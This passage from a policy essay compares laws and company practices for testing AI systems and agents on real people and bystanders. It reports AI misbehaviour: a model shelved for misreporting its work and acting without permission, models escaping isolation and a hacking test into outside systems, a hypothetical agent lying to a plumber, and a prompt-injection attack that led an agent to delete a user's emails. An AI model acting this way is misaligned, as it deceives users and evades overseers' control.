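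Deaths are rarer still, at about 40,000 a year on American roads, or roughly one for every 80 million miles driven. A company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher. All the companies in California together would take nearly 27 years to drive that far at their recent pace of 9 million test miles a year. Consumer Watchdog quotes the research organisation RAND, which similarly concluded that proving safety takes hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes billions.

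Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, across all its cities. Even with no deaths, that distance would only rule out death rates above one per 57 million miles. Each death would raise that limit, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two. The distance is enough to compare rates of less serious crashes, and Waymo publishes such comparisons with human drivers on similar roads. But a company can collect that much evidence only after it has put a large fleet on the streets.

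The rule of three also assumes the most favourable result, a test with no crashes. California requires the miles, but does not require them to be free of crashes. In the first stage, a safety driver prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused, so a clean record shows that the driver and the software are safe together. The calculation also assumes a constant crash rate, but the rate may change after a software update or a move to busier roads.

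A regulator therefore needs an event that is common enough to count in a short test and that also predicts crashes. Disengagements were common enough: Nuro reported 244, enough to estimate its rate to within about 15%. But that rate depended partly on what its drivers had been told. Hard braking is a better measure because sensors can detect it and the same thresholds apply to every company. Different roads would still distort the comparison, and some hard braking prevents crashes. Because the same companies also report miles and collisions, the DMV can at least check over the next few years whether cars that brake hard more often also crash more often. It would have better evidence if it also required braking reports from deployed cars, which drive most of the miles.

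The DMV can act before it has such statistics. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents, calling the company's cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

The rule of three also applies to the invented email agent. Suppose its first month of testing reaches 500,000 outsiders and seriously harms none of them. The true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 167,000. At that rate, after a release to all 5 million subscribers, the agents would reach 50 million outsiders a month and seriously harm 300 of them. The company also cannot be sure that the first month was free of harm if the plumbers send their complaints to the subscribers.

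## Which laws already require approval or consent for testing AI in real conditions?

California's permits cover only self-driving vehicles on public roads. The European Union's AI Act covers tests of many kinds of AI, including medical devices and software that ranks job applicants, and usually requires both an authority's approval and participants' consent. Utah supervises trials in which AI prescribes medicine, and China requires ethics review of some AI research. A bill in the US Congress would have required consent for large platforms' experiments on their users. None of these measures clearly requires a company to get consent from someone like the plumber.

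### The European Union's conditions for a real-world test

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. Others are part of products, such as certain medical devices, that already need safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I.

A company must normally meet these duties before it sells a high-risk system or puts it into use, but Article 60 lets it test the system on real people first. Such a trial does not count as a release under the Act if the company meets all the conditions in Article 60 or runs the trial in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator supervises tests of new products. The company cannot avoid the conditions by calling the trial research, because the Act's exemption for research and development does not cover real-world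 testing, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

The main steps, as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, are these:

1. The company writes a testing plan that covers the aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, in the country where it will test.
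2. The authority approves or refuses the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
3. The company registers the test, which gets an EU-wide identification number.
4. The test may last six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first and explains why.
5. Qualified staff oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
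6. If a serious incident occurs, the company reports it and immediately reduces the danger, or else suspends or ends the test.

The authority can inspect the test without warning, and Article 76 lets it suspend or end a test that breaks the conditions. The company is liable for any damage under ordinary EU and national law. However, the public may never hear of the test, because under Article 71 only the authorities and the European Commission can see the registration unless the company agrees to make it public.

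Participants must consent beforehand. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 61*, the company must first explain clearly the test's purpose, what inconvenience it may cause and how long their participation will last. It must also explain that they can refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how they can ask for a decision to be reversed. Each participant gets a copy of the dated consent. Those who withdraw can have their data deleted, though this does not undo what the company has already done.

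Accepting terms of service would fall far short of this standard. Unlike the Common Rule, Article 60 has no general waiver for low-risk tests, so a company cannot rely on the article to compare two hiring tools on applicants who don't know about the comparison.

The one exception is for law enforcement. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and their data must be deleted afterwards. A wrongful arrest resulting from a test would plainly violate the ban on negative effects, but the person arrested would have trouble proving it because law-enforcement tests are recorded in a non-public part of the database.

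### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The regulation extends Article 60, which had covered only the uses in Annex III, to AI in many Annex I products, including medical devices.

National governments can now allow real-world tests for another group of products, including cars, aircraft and machinery, under their own frameworks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, these frameworks must require the subjects' consent and a testing plan agreed with an authority, but they need not require registration in the EU database or reversible outcomes. Leaving out reversibility is understandable because nobody can reverse a collision, but it removes a safeguard from the tests most likely to injure someone.

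The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 to August 2028 for Annex I products. National governments have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes. Articles 60 and 61 are outside the postponed part of the Act, so they have applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives the same date for the new testing provisions.

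Article 60 lets a company test a system before meeting the high-risk duties, but those duties do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a company that wants to try a hiring tool on real applicants can simply release it, subject to other laws such as those on data protection and discrimination. It has little reason to file a plan and ask for consent. An authority could argue that Article 60 binds anyone who runs a real-world test of a listed system, but then testing a hiring tool would be harder than releasing it untested. Extending the Common Rule to companies without also controlling releases would create the same incentive to release systems untested.

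### Does the EU law cover a general-purpose agent, or its bystanders?

The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended purpose, as stated in the company's instructions, advertising and technical documents. An AI agent is therefore not high-risk merely because it acts on its own. Haggling with tradespeople is not among the uses listed in Annex III, so the email company would not need approval for its trial. If the company sold the same agent for sifting job applications from plumbers, the agent would be high-risk.

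A business could also use a general-purpose agent to sift applications without any encouragement from the agent's maker. Under the Act, that business then counts as the provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original maker must help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker can therefore limit its responsibility by stating this restriction, even if it knows that customers ignore it.

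The Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Under a more useful change, the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it may open an EU-wide sandbox for them. A leading AI company could test an email agent there under supervision, but the sandbox rules don't require it to.

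The consent rule protects "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in a test, but it doesn't define participating. Subjects must include more than volunteers, because the law-enforcement exception deals with subjects who have not been asked for consent. An applicant whose CV the software ranks is therefore probably a subject, while a former employer named in the CV probably is not and would not have to consent. Such bystanders can still claim damages, since the company's liability is not limited to harm to subjects.

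Article 50 isn't about testing, but it may help the plumber more. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has also applied since August 2026. Under this rule, a plumber in Europe would probably learn that software is writing the emails, but not that a company is comparing the results.

### Utah's supervised pilots

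Utah offers companies temporary, conditional relief from a state rule that blocks a product, such as a rule that only a licensed clinician may prescribe medicine. It doesn't put conditions on AI tests in general, so the email company would have no reason to apply if no Utah rule stopped its agent from haggling.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office, which the legislature created in 2024, cannot grant relief alone. The agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the agreement. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended twice, by 12 months each time. The office can end it at any time and for any reason.

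In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and other skin treatments. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The state office describes the stages differently. It says two independent physicians approve each prescription at first. The company can apply to move on only after the AI has agreed with the physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and has never missed a warning sign that should have stopped it. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month. The difference matters because an agreement rate, unlike a patient count, tests whether the AI was right.

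Even 500 patients without a serious injury would be weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three the true injury rate could still be as high as one in 167. The limits on what the AI may do probably protect patients better. It cannot treat children, pregnant patients or severe acne, and it cannot prescribe pills. After a critical failure or a severe reaction, the company must inform the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription.

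Utah law requires companies to disclose AI in regulated occupations, and each agreement must specify what else consumers are told. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company to send its user terms to the state before launch. The terms may not exclude Nolla's liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. Nolla also may not sell patients' data or imply that Utah endorses its product.

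Patients choose the service, so they are volunteers if Nolla makes clear that it is a trial. They can ask for a free consultation with a human physician at any hour. The state publishes the agreement, although few patients seeking acne cream will read it. The pilot has hardly any bystanders, which makes it much easier to supervise than an agent that writes to strangers.

### China's ethics review

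China's *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*, in force on a trial basis since December 2023, require ethics review of research that tests, surveys or observes people or uses their personal data. They apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals, regardless of who pays for the work. They also cover some work without human participants if it could threaten health, the environment or public order, so a committee can consider harm to bystanders.

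Institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research must set up a committee of at least seven people, including outsiders. The committee normally decides within 30 days. It checks how the researchers will obtain consent, and can later suspend or end the project. A company can appoint its own committee, which makes it similar to the voluntary boards some scholars have proposed for A/B tests, except that the law requires it.

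Certain projects need a second review by outside experts, including the development of systems that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve safety or health risks. A persuasion experiment like the one on Reddit might fall into the first group, but a haggling agent would probably fall into neither. The email company might still need its own committee's approval, since it would be observing how plumbers respond. That depends on whether a routine product trial counts as a "science and technology activity", and a company could argue that it does not.

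In August 2025, China's industry ministry published draft rules specifically for AI ethics. They proposed service centres that could review projects for other organisations, which would help small companies without a committee.

### The DETOUR Act and a later bill

Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the DETOUR Act in 2019, mainly to stop large platforms from using misleading designs to get people's consent or data. It would also have required platforms with more than 100 million users to get informed consent from every user they placed in a group for a behavioural or psychological experiment. Agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted as consent.

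Each platform would also have had to set up an independent review board that could approve, change or reject such research, and register the board with the Federal Trade Commission. At least every 90 days, it would have had to publish a list of experiments meant to increase engagement or sales and tell users which ones they had been in. These rules would have given Facebook's users most of what critics of the emotion study wanted.

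Congress did not pass the bill or the versions its sponsors reintroduced in 2021 and 2023. The bill would probably have covered OpenAI's test of the flattering ChatGPT update, if comparing users' reactions counts as behavioural research. The email company, with 5 million subscribers, would have been too small to be covered. Even at larger companies, the consent rule would have protected only users.

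A more recent bill, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, would loosen control over tests. Introduced in September 2025, it would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A company could launch and retire several generations of agents in that time, so such a waiver would be more like a long exemption than a test.

### The four approaches compared

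| | EU, Article 60 | Utah pilots | China's 2023 measures | DETOUR Act (never passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | A real-world test of a high-risk system before release | A company wants relief from a state rule | Research on people, or with certain other ethical risks | A behavioural experiment by a platform with over 100 million users |
| Who approves | A national authority; silence for 30 days usually counts as approval | The state AI office and the agency for that field | The institution's committee, plus outside experts for some projects | The platform's independent review board |
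| Whose consent is needed | Subjects, with an exception for law enforcement | Patients choose the service; each agreement sets what they are told | Research participants | Every user in the experiment |
| Who can stop the test | The authority; a subject can withdraw | The AI office | The committee | The board could reject it |
| What is published | Nothing about the test, unless the company agrees | The agreement and a yearly report to the legislature | The review procedures | A list of engagement and sales experiments every 90 days |

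### Objections from developers

Updates are a bigger problem than delay, which is developers' usual complaint. An authority in the EU can hold up a test for 30 days, which is not long compared with a six-month test, and in many cases the company can start if the authority does not respond. But a company that changes its agent every week needs to know which changes require a new plan, and Article 60 does not specify them. The European Commission still has to set out the details of the plan and could clarify this there.

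Taking part in a sandbox may be "very complex and challenging" for companies, according to *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, a commentary on the proposed amendments by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Article 60 is meant to be simpler, which is partly why developers of medical devices and similar products benefit from its extension.

Unclear scope is the more serious objection. The maker of a general-purpose agent cannot foresee every use, and a small change in how the agent is advertised may put it in the high-risk category. The DETOUR Act risked covering too much, because "behavioural experiment" could have included a test of button colours. A rule based on what an agent can do, such as spend money or write to strangers, would be easier for a company to apply, but none of the four uses one.

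### Objections from critics of sandboxes

Critics object that a sandbox can remove a protection before anyone knows whether the replacement works. Utah's best-known dispute concerns Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported that the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and wrote that licensed practitioners should oversee refills.

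The state refused the next day to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan, and that the board had only an advisory role. The physician's approval is a good reason not to stop the pilot at once, but it does not answer the board's worry about later stages, when the AI would act first and physicians would check afterwards. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

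The state office now takes new proposals to a working group of the board. It has also tightened its agreement with Doctronic. Originally, Doctronic could apply to move the pilot out of its first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each of the 200 drugs on the list. The agreement now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. The office has not said who prompted the change, but outsiders can find a weak threshold like this only if the agreement is public. Under the EU's rules, they would not see the testing plan.

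Utah's office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, so it has a reason to want its pilots to succeed. It says it checks companies' key figures and uses independent auditors, which should help. Its power to end a pilot without giving a reason is stronger than any power California's regulator had over Cruise before 2026, but it is useful only if the office is willing to disappoint a company it has chosen to help.

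Which programs a state chooses to pilot matters as much as how it oversees them. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) mentions that Utah's agreements also cover a youth therapy program being tested in some schools. An adult with acne can easily see a doctor instead, but a teenager whose school offers a therapy app may have no other help and may not feel free to refuse.

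## How do companies release AI agents in stages today?

A company with a general-purpose agent usually decides for itself when to let more people use it, whereas Nolla needed Utah's agreement before its AI could prescribe acne cream. Large developers tend to release agents in a similar order of stages, though they sometimes merge or skip stages.

| Stage | Who uses the agent | What usually decides the next step |
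|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Tests of the model and its safeguards |
| Staff use | Employees, for real work | How it behaves in that work |
| Limited preview | A capped or invited group | Error rates, resistance to attacks, user reports |
| Paying tiers | Subscribers, often on the dearest plans first | Computing costs and demand, as well as safety |
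| General release | Anyone | The company can still restrict or withdraw the agent |

An employee's agent with internet access can bother a stranger as easily as a subscriber's can.

### How OpenAI decides when a model moves on

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it enters the next stage. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) describes the document in detail in *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safety Measures for AI in Development*.

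During research, OpenAI keeps a model off the internet and monitors what it does, rather than relying on its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. Once employees use the model for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model would have handled it.

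Staff use is an in-deployment test because OpenAI uses what it learns there to decide on a public release. Before that release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, checks the monitoring warnings from staff use, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also publishes a "system card" with its test results.

OpenAI's safety reviewers have less power than an institutional review board (IRB), because the company's leadership can overrule them, while a university's officials cannot overrule an IRB's refusal. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reads one report on what the model can do and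 another on the safeguards, and then judges the remaining risk.

The framework also sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. These thresholds are for severe harms, so an agent that costs each plumber $80 would fall far below them no matter how many plumbers it wrote to.

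OpenAI also wants to use safety cases, the structured arguments that California's driverless-car companies must describe to the DMV. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, an OpenAI paper, proposes that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI both writes the safety case for its own model and decides whether it is convincing, whereas California's DMV can refuse a permit if it finds a company's evidence unconvincing.

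Outside assessors could make that arrangement more credible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) introduces a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors with this access can find things that readers of a system card can't, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

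### A model that failed the review

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also less honest with users about what it had or had not done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

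Either fault would weaken the other protections around an agent. A confirmation prompt is useless if the agent doesn't stop to ask, and a user who relies on the agent's account of its work can't correct a mistake the agent conceals. The subscriber might also never learn what the agent had told a plumber, which would leave the plumber worse off too.

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying that development should be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users. Shelving the model was a clear improvement on OpenAI's handling of the flattering GPT-4o update, which it released in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts. Researchers raised their concerns about the newer model during internal testing, before customers found the problem.

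Still, this is one case, and Zeff calls it rare for a major developer. It shows that a company can stop a release it badly wants, but not that it will do so reliably. A regulator would also want to know how many models barely passed, what the standard was, and whether it has changed.

### A preview with 1,000 users

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) is unusually informative about a limited preview. In August 2025, Anthropic let 1,000 subscribers to its most expensive individual plan try an agent that could read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in their browsers. Anthropic also published results of tests for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email.

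The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences. In one test, an email claimed the user's mailbox needed cleaning for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. The defences cut the success rate to 11.2%. Anthropic said it wanted to learn from real use before a wider release. By December 2025, it had opened the extension to all its paying subscribers.

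An 11.2% success rate means that a user whose agent met attacks like those in the test could expect roughly one in nine to work. The rate does not apply to all errands, because attackers target few ordinary ones. Publishing it gave volunteers a much better idea of the risk than a label reading "experimental" would have. But it measured only attacks on the user, not how often the agent would mislead or pester other people.

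A preview this small can reveal only common faults. Even if none of the 1,000 users had a serious accident, the rule of three would still allow for up to 30,000 serious accidents among 10 million users.

### Dots and Muse

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That averages over 220,000 new accounts a day, so Muse gained as many accounts about every six and a half minutes as Anthropic's preview had users. Many Muse account holders may have tried it once and stopped, and the total doesn't show how many errands the agents ran or how many strangers they contacted.

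OpenAI released its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers on its higher-priced tiers in September 2026 and to those paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, and can do so on their own initiative. This makes it harder to judge whether the user implicitly authorized an action, because there may be no specific instruction to compare it with.

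Releasing an agent to subscribers on expensive plans first limits the number of users and the demand for computing power. It may also attract people who know the technology better and will report faults. However, subscribers who pay more are not necessarily more careful with other people's time, and they may give an agent more to do to get their money's worth. To limit the effect on bystanders, a company would have to consider what each agent does as well as how many people have one.

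### What the protections do

Most agents ask the user to confirm certain actions. Anthropic's browser agent was supposed to ask before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a trial in which an earlier browser agent did 100 typical tasks without confirmations. It made 13 harmful mistakes, five of which were irreversible or potentially severe, such as sending an email to the wrong person. In a separate test, the released version asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

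The prompt also has to appear before the agent pays or sends the message, as Shi and DiFranzo point out. Only six of their 63 documents clearly showed a check placed before a consequential action, although another 40 mentioned something similar.

Even a well-timed approval prompt leaves the decision to the person who benefits. If the agent had shown the subscriber its email to the plumber, she would have known that its claim about a cheaper offer was false. She could have deleted the claim, but she might have sent the email anyway.

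Blocking a site works even when nobody is watching the agent. Anthropic blocked its browser agent from using financial services and sites with adult or pirated content. Such blocks are reliable against dangers the company has foreseen. But an agent that writes to tradespeople uses an ordinary email account, and the company could not block that without making the agent useless.

Spending limits work in a similar way. A user might let the agent spend up to $50 without asking, and the payment system would block anything above that. The limit protects the user from large purchases they didn't approve, but it doesn't help the plumber, who lost $80 because the agent spent too little.

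Companies also monitor agents, using software and sometimes people to check what they are doing. OpenAI screens requests and actions for signs of danger. It also requires employees who use Codex to have an automatic reviewer by default, which sends risky-looking actions back to them. After a release, it searches across accounts for hacking, work on biological weapons, attempts to copy the model, and misbehaviour by the model, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. These categories don't clearly cover a subscriber whose agent pesters plumbers.

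A monitor also needs a quick way to stop the agent. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control for research work that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a great improvement, but an agent can still send many emails in the 15 minutes before anyone notices a problem.

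Rollback can mean restoring an earlier version of the model or undoing what the agent did. Companies can usually restore an earlier model within a day or so, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Whether they can undo what the agent did depends on the action. A programmer can restore yesterday's copy of a file, but nobody can take back an email that has been read, and a cancelled non-refundable ticket calls for compensation.

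### How often do users approve or interrupt?

Confirmation prompts protect people only if users read them. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate is not a fault in itself, but someone who has approved a dozen requests in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely.

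Many users stop reading the approval prompts and let the agent proceed without them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed records from Claude Code, using software that summarises sessions without staff reading them. Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

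Anthropic also counted how often users interrupted a turn, which is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. According to Anthropic, beginners interrupt less because they check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

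That is plausible, but the count alone cannot confirm it. Imagine three programmers whose agents each make a mistake in ten of 100 turns:

| Programmer | How she or he supervises | Mistakes stopped | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Reads every request and refuses the bad ones | 10 | 0 |
| Finn | Approves automatically but watches closely | 9 | 9 |
| Gus | Approves automatically and goes to lunch | 0 | 0 |

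Eva is the most careful of the three and Gus the least, yet both have an interruption rate of zero. If Finn's rate fell from 9% to 4% next month, the agent might have improved, or Finn might have started watching it less. California's disengagement reports had the same weakness.

Users also interrupt for reasons unrelated to danger. When Anthropic classified the reasons, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways. People who disliked the agent will have given up long before their 750th session, and those who stayed may set it harder tasks.

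Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent detects that it is unsure, but they don't catch mistakes it makes with confidence.

Interruption rates would be more informative if the company also checked a random sample of turns for mistakes, including turns that nobody interrupted. It could then calculate the share of mistakes that users caught, which is 100% for Eva, 90% for Finn and 0% for Gus. For an agent that sends email, somebody would also have to decide whether a successful bluff counts as a mistake, because users would seldom interrupt one and the plumber has no way to.

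### What companies publish about non-users

Anthropic's autonomy study comes closest to measuring what agents do to the outside world. It examined about a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified 0.8% of these actions, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Both figures are a model's estimates from a partial view of each system. Irreversibility is also a poor measure of harm, because most emails to customers do no damage, and an agent can waste a plumber's afternoon without doing anything irreversible.

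In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI published its investigation, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which their models reached real organisations.

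Those tests took place inside the companies, when the agents had no customers. The usual assumption that risk grows with the number of users in a staged rollout therefore doesn't account for some of the best-documented harm to outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers catastrophic risks from models the company has released, but it covers internal use only where a model might get around oversight.

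OpenAI now investigates any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where the company considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This should bring out more cases than waiting for journalists to find them. But the company still decides what to disclose, and the policy suits break-ins better than thousands of small losses that trigger no alarm.

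Shi and DiFranzo found effects on outsiders clearly described in 30 of their 63 documents. Hardly any of the 30 explained how an affected person would be notified or could challenge what the agent had done. The only document with a clear way to object was about designing AI that people can challenge, and did not describe a working agent.

The study is weak evidence about companies' practices. Forty-six of the documents were research papers, whose authors had little reason to describe a complaints department, and one person did the main classification. But none of the 17 other documents, which included technical manuals and governance frameworks, clearly explained how to repair a mistake.

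A complaint form on the company's website would only partly fill this gap. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a colleague or customer may notice a changed record without knowing that an agent changed it.

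## Which safeguards from medicine, A/B testing and driving would work for agents?

Some of the people agents contact can already object. In November 2026, Google made its Gemini agent free in six countries and let American users have it phone businesses. In an example from Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), the agent called two car dealerships at once to book a service and immediately said it was an AI. Businesses can opt out of the calls. For similar calls from Search and Maps, Google promises to limit repeat calls and not to call late at night, and it offers a form for reporting problems.

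Other fields impose safeguards like these by law. Whether they would work for agents depends on what makes them work in their home fields.

### Identification and a contact line

A pedestrian can read a driverless car's number plate without the company's help, but an email that an agent sends from its user's own address has no similar mark. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 21 of the 30 agents it examined had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that finding and notifying everyone an agent affects is a considerable engineering problem. Notifying someone the agent emails, such as a plumber, is easy because the company only has to add a line to the email.

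A label should also help people find whoever is responsible for the agent. Chan and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving agents IDs so that services can flag one that malfunctions. Without IDs, a service can still block a faulty agent, but the agent can then cause the same trouble elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a more private system, in which an affected party reports an interaction and the vendor traces it to the session that produced it. The plumber would need only a reference code at the foot of the email and a company that is required to respond when someone quotes the code.

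A plumber complaining about an agent can wait longer for an answer than an ambulance crew stuck behind a driverless car, but agents may draw many more complaints. If 1% of the half a million outsiders in the hypothetical trial complained, the company would receive 5,000 complaints a month, and 500,000 a month after a full release. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) also raises the question of how reporting systems would cope with a flood of spurious reports.

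Opting out also covers only one company at a time. A plumber who opts out of Google's calls can still get calls from Meta's Muse, which began phoning businesses for all its paying US subscribers in November (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Tradespeople would need a single list that every company has to check, like the do-not-call registers for telemarketing.

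### Review, consent and permission

A medical review board examines the plan before a study exposes anyone to risk, and can reject it. A law could give a board the same powers over agent trials. Competent members would be harder to find, and they would have to consider bystanders as well as subjects.

A board could not review every weekly update, but it could approve limits on what the agent may do. For instance, the company could reword the agent's emails freely but would need a new review before letting the agent phone people or spend money. This is an inference from the faster procedure that American boards already use for minor changes, and nobody has shown that it would work for agents.

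Consent is easier to get from users than in much of medicine, since a company can reach every subscriber on screen. It could ask them before letting an agent write or pay in their names. For comparisons between two acceptable versions, Michelle Meyer's argument about A/B tests supports a general notice with an opt-out. Neither safeguard protects people who aren't users, such as a plumber the agent contacts.

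Permission from a community requires someone entitled to give it, such as a forum's moderators. Website owners also have a crude way to refuse, which is to list the pages that automated visitors should avoid in a file called robots.txt. For 16 of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the developers did not clearly explain how the agents handle such files and other barriers.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require the platforms it covers to admit authorised agents on the same terms as users, including for posting content, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Platforms could still set security conditions, but communities on those platforms might find it harder to keep agents out.

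### Stages and safety cases

Drug trials start with small groups, and California requires self-driving cars to cover a minimum mileage between stages. Companies already release agents in steps, but they define those steps by the number of users. Google, for example, usually shows an early feature to about 1% of searchers and then 10%, according to Search Engine Journal. To protect outsiders such as plumbers, a threshold should limit how many of them the agents contact.

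One useful safeguard from medicine is to test a system before its output reaches anyone it could affect. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes "silent deployment", in which software runs in a hospital before clinicians see its recommendations. Each later stage requires preset criteria, named people in charge and a way to roll back. An email agent could write drafts that it never sends. Reviewers would see its bluffs, but not how plumbers would respond to them.

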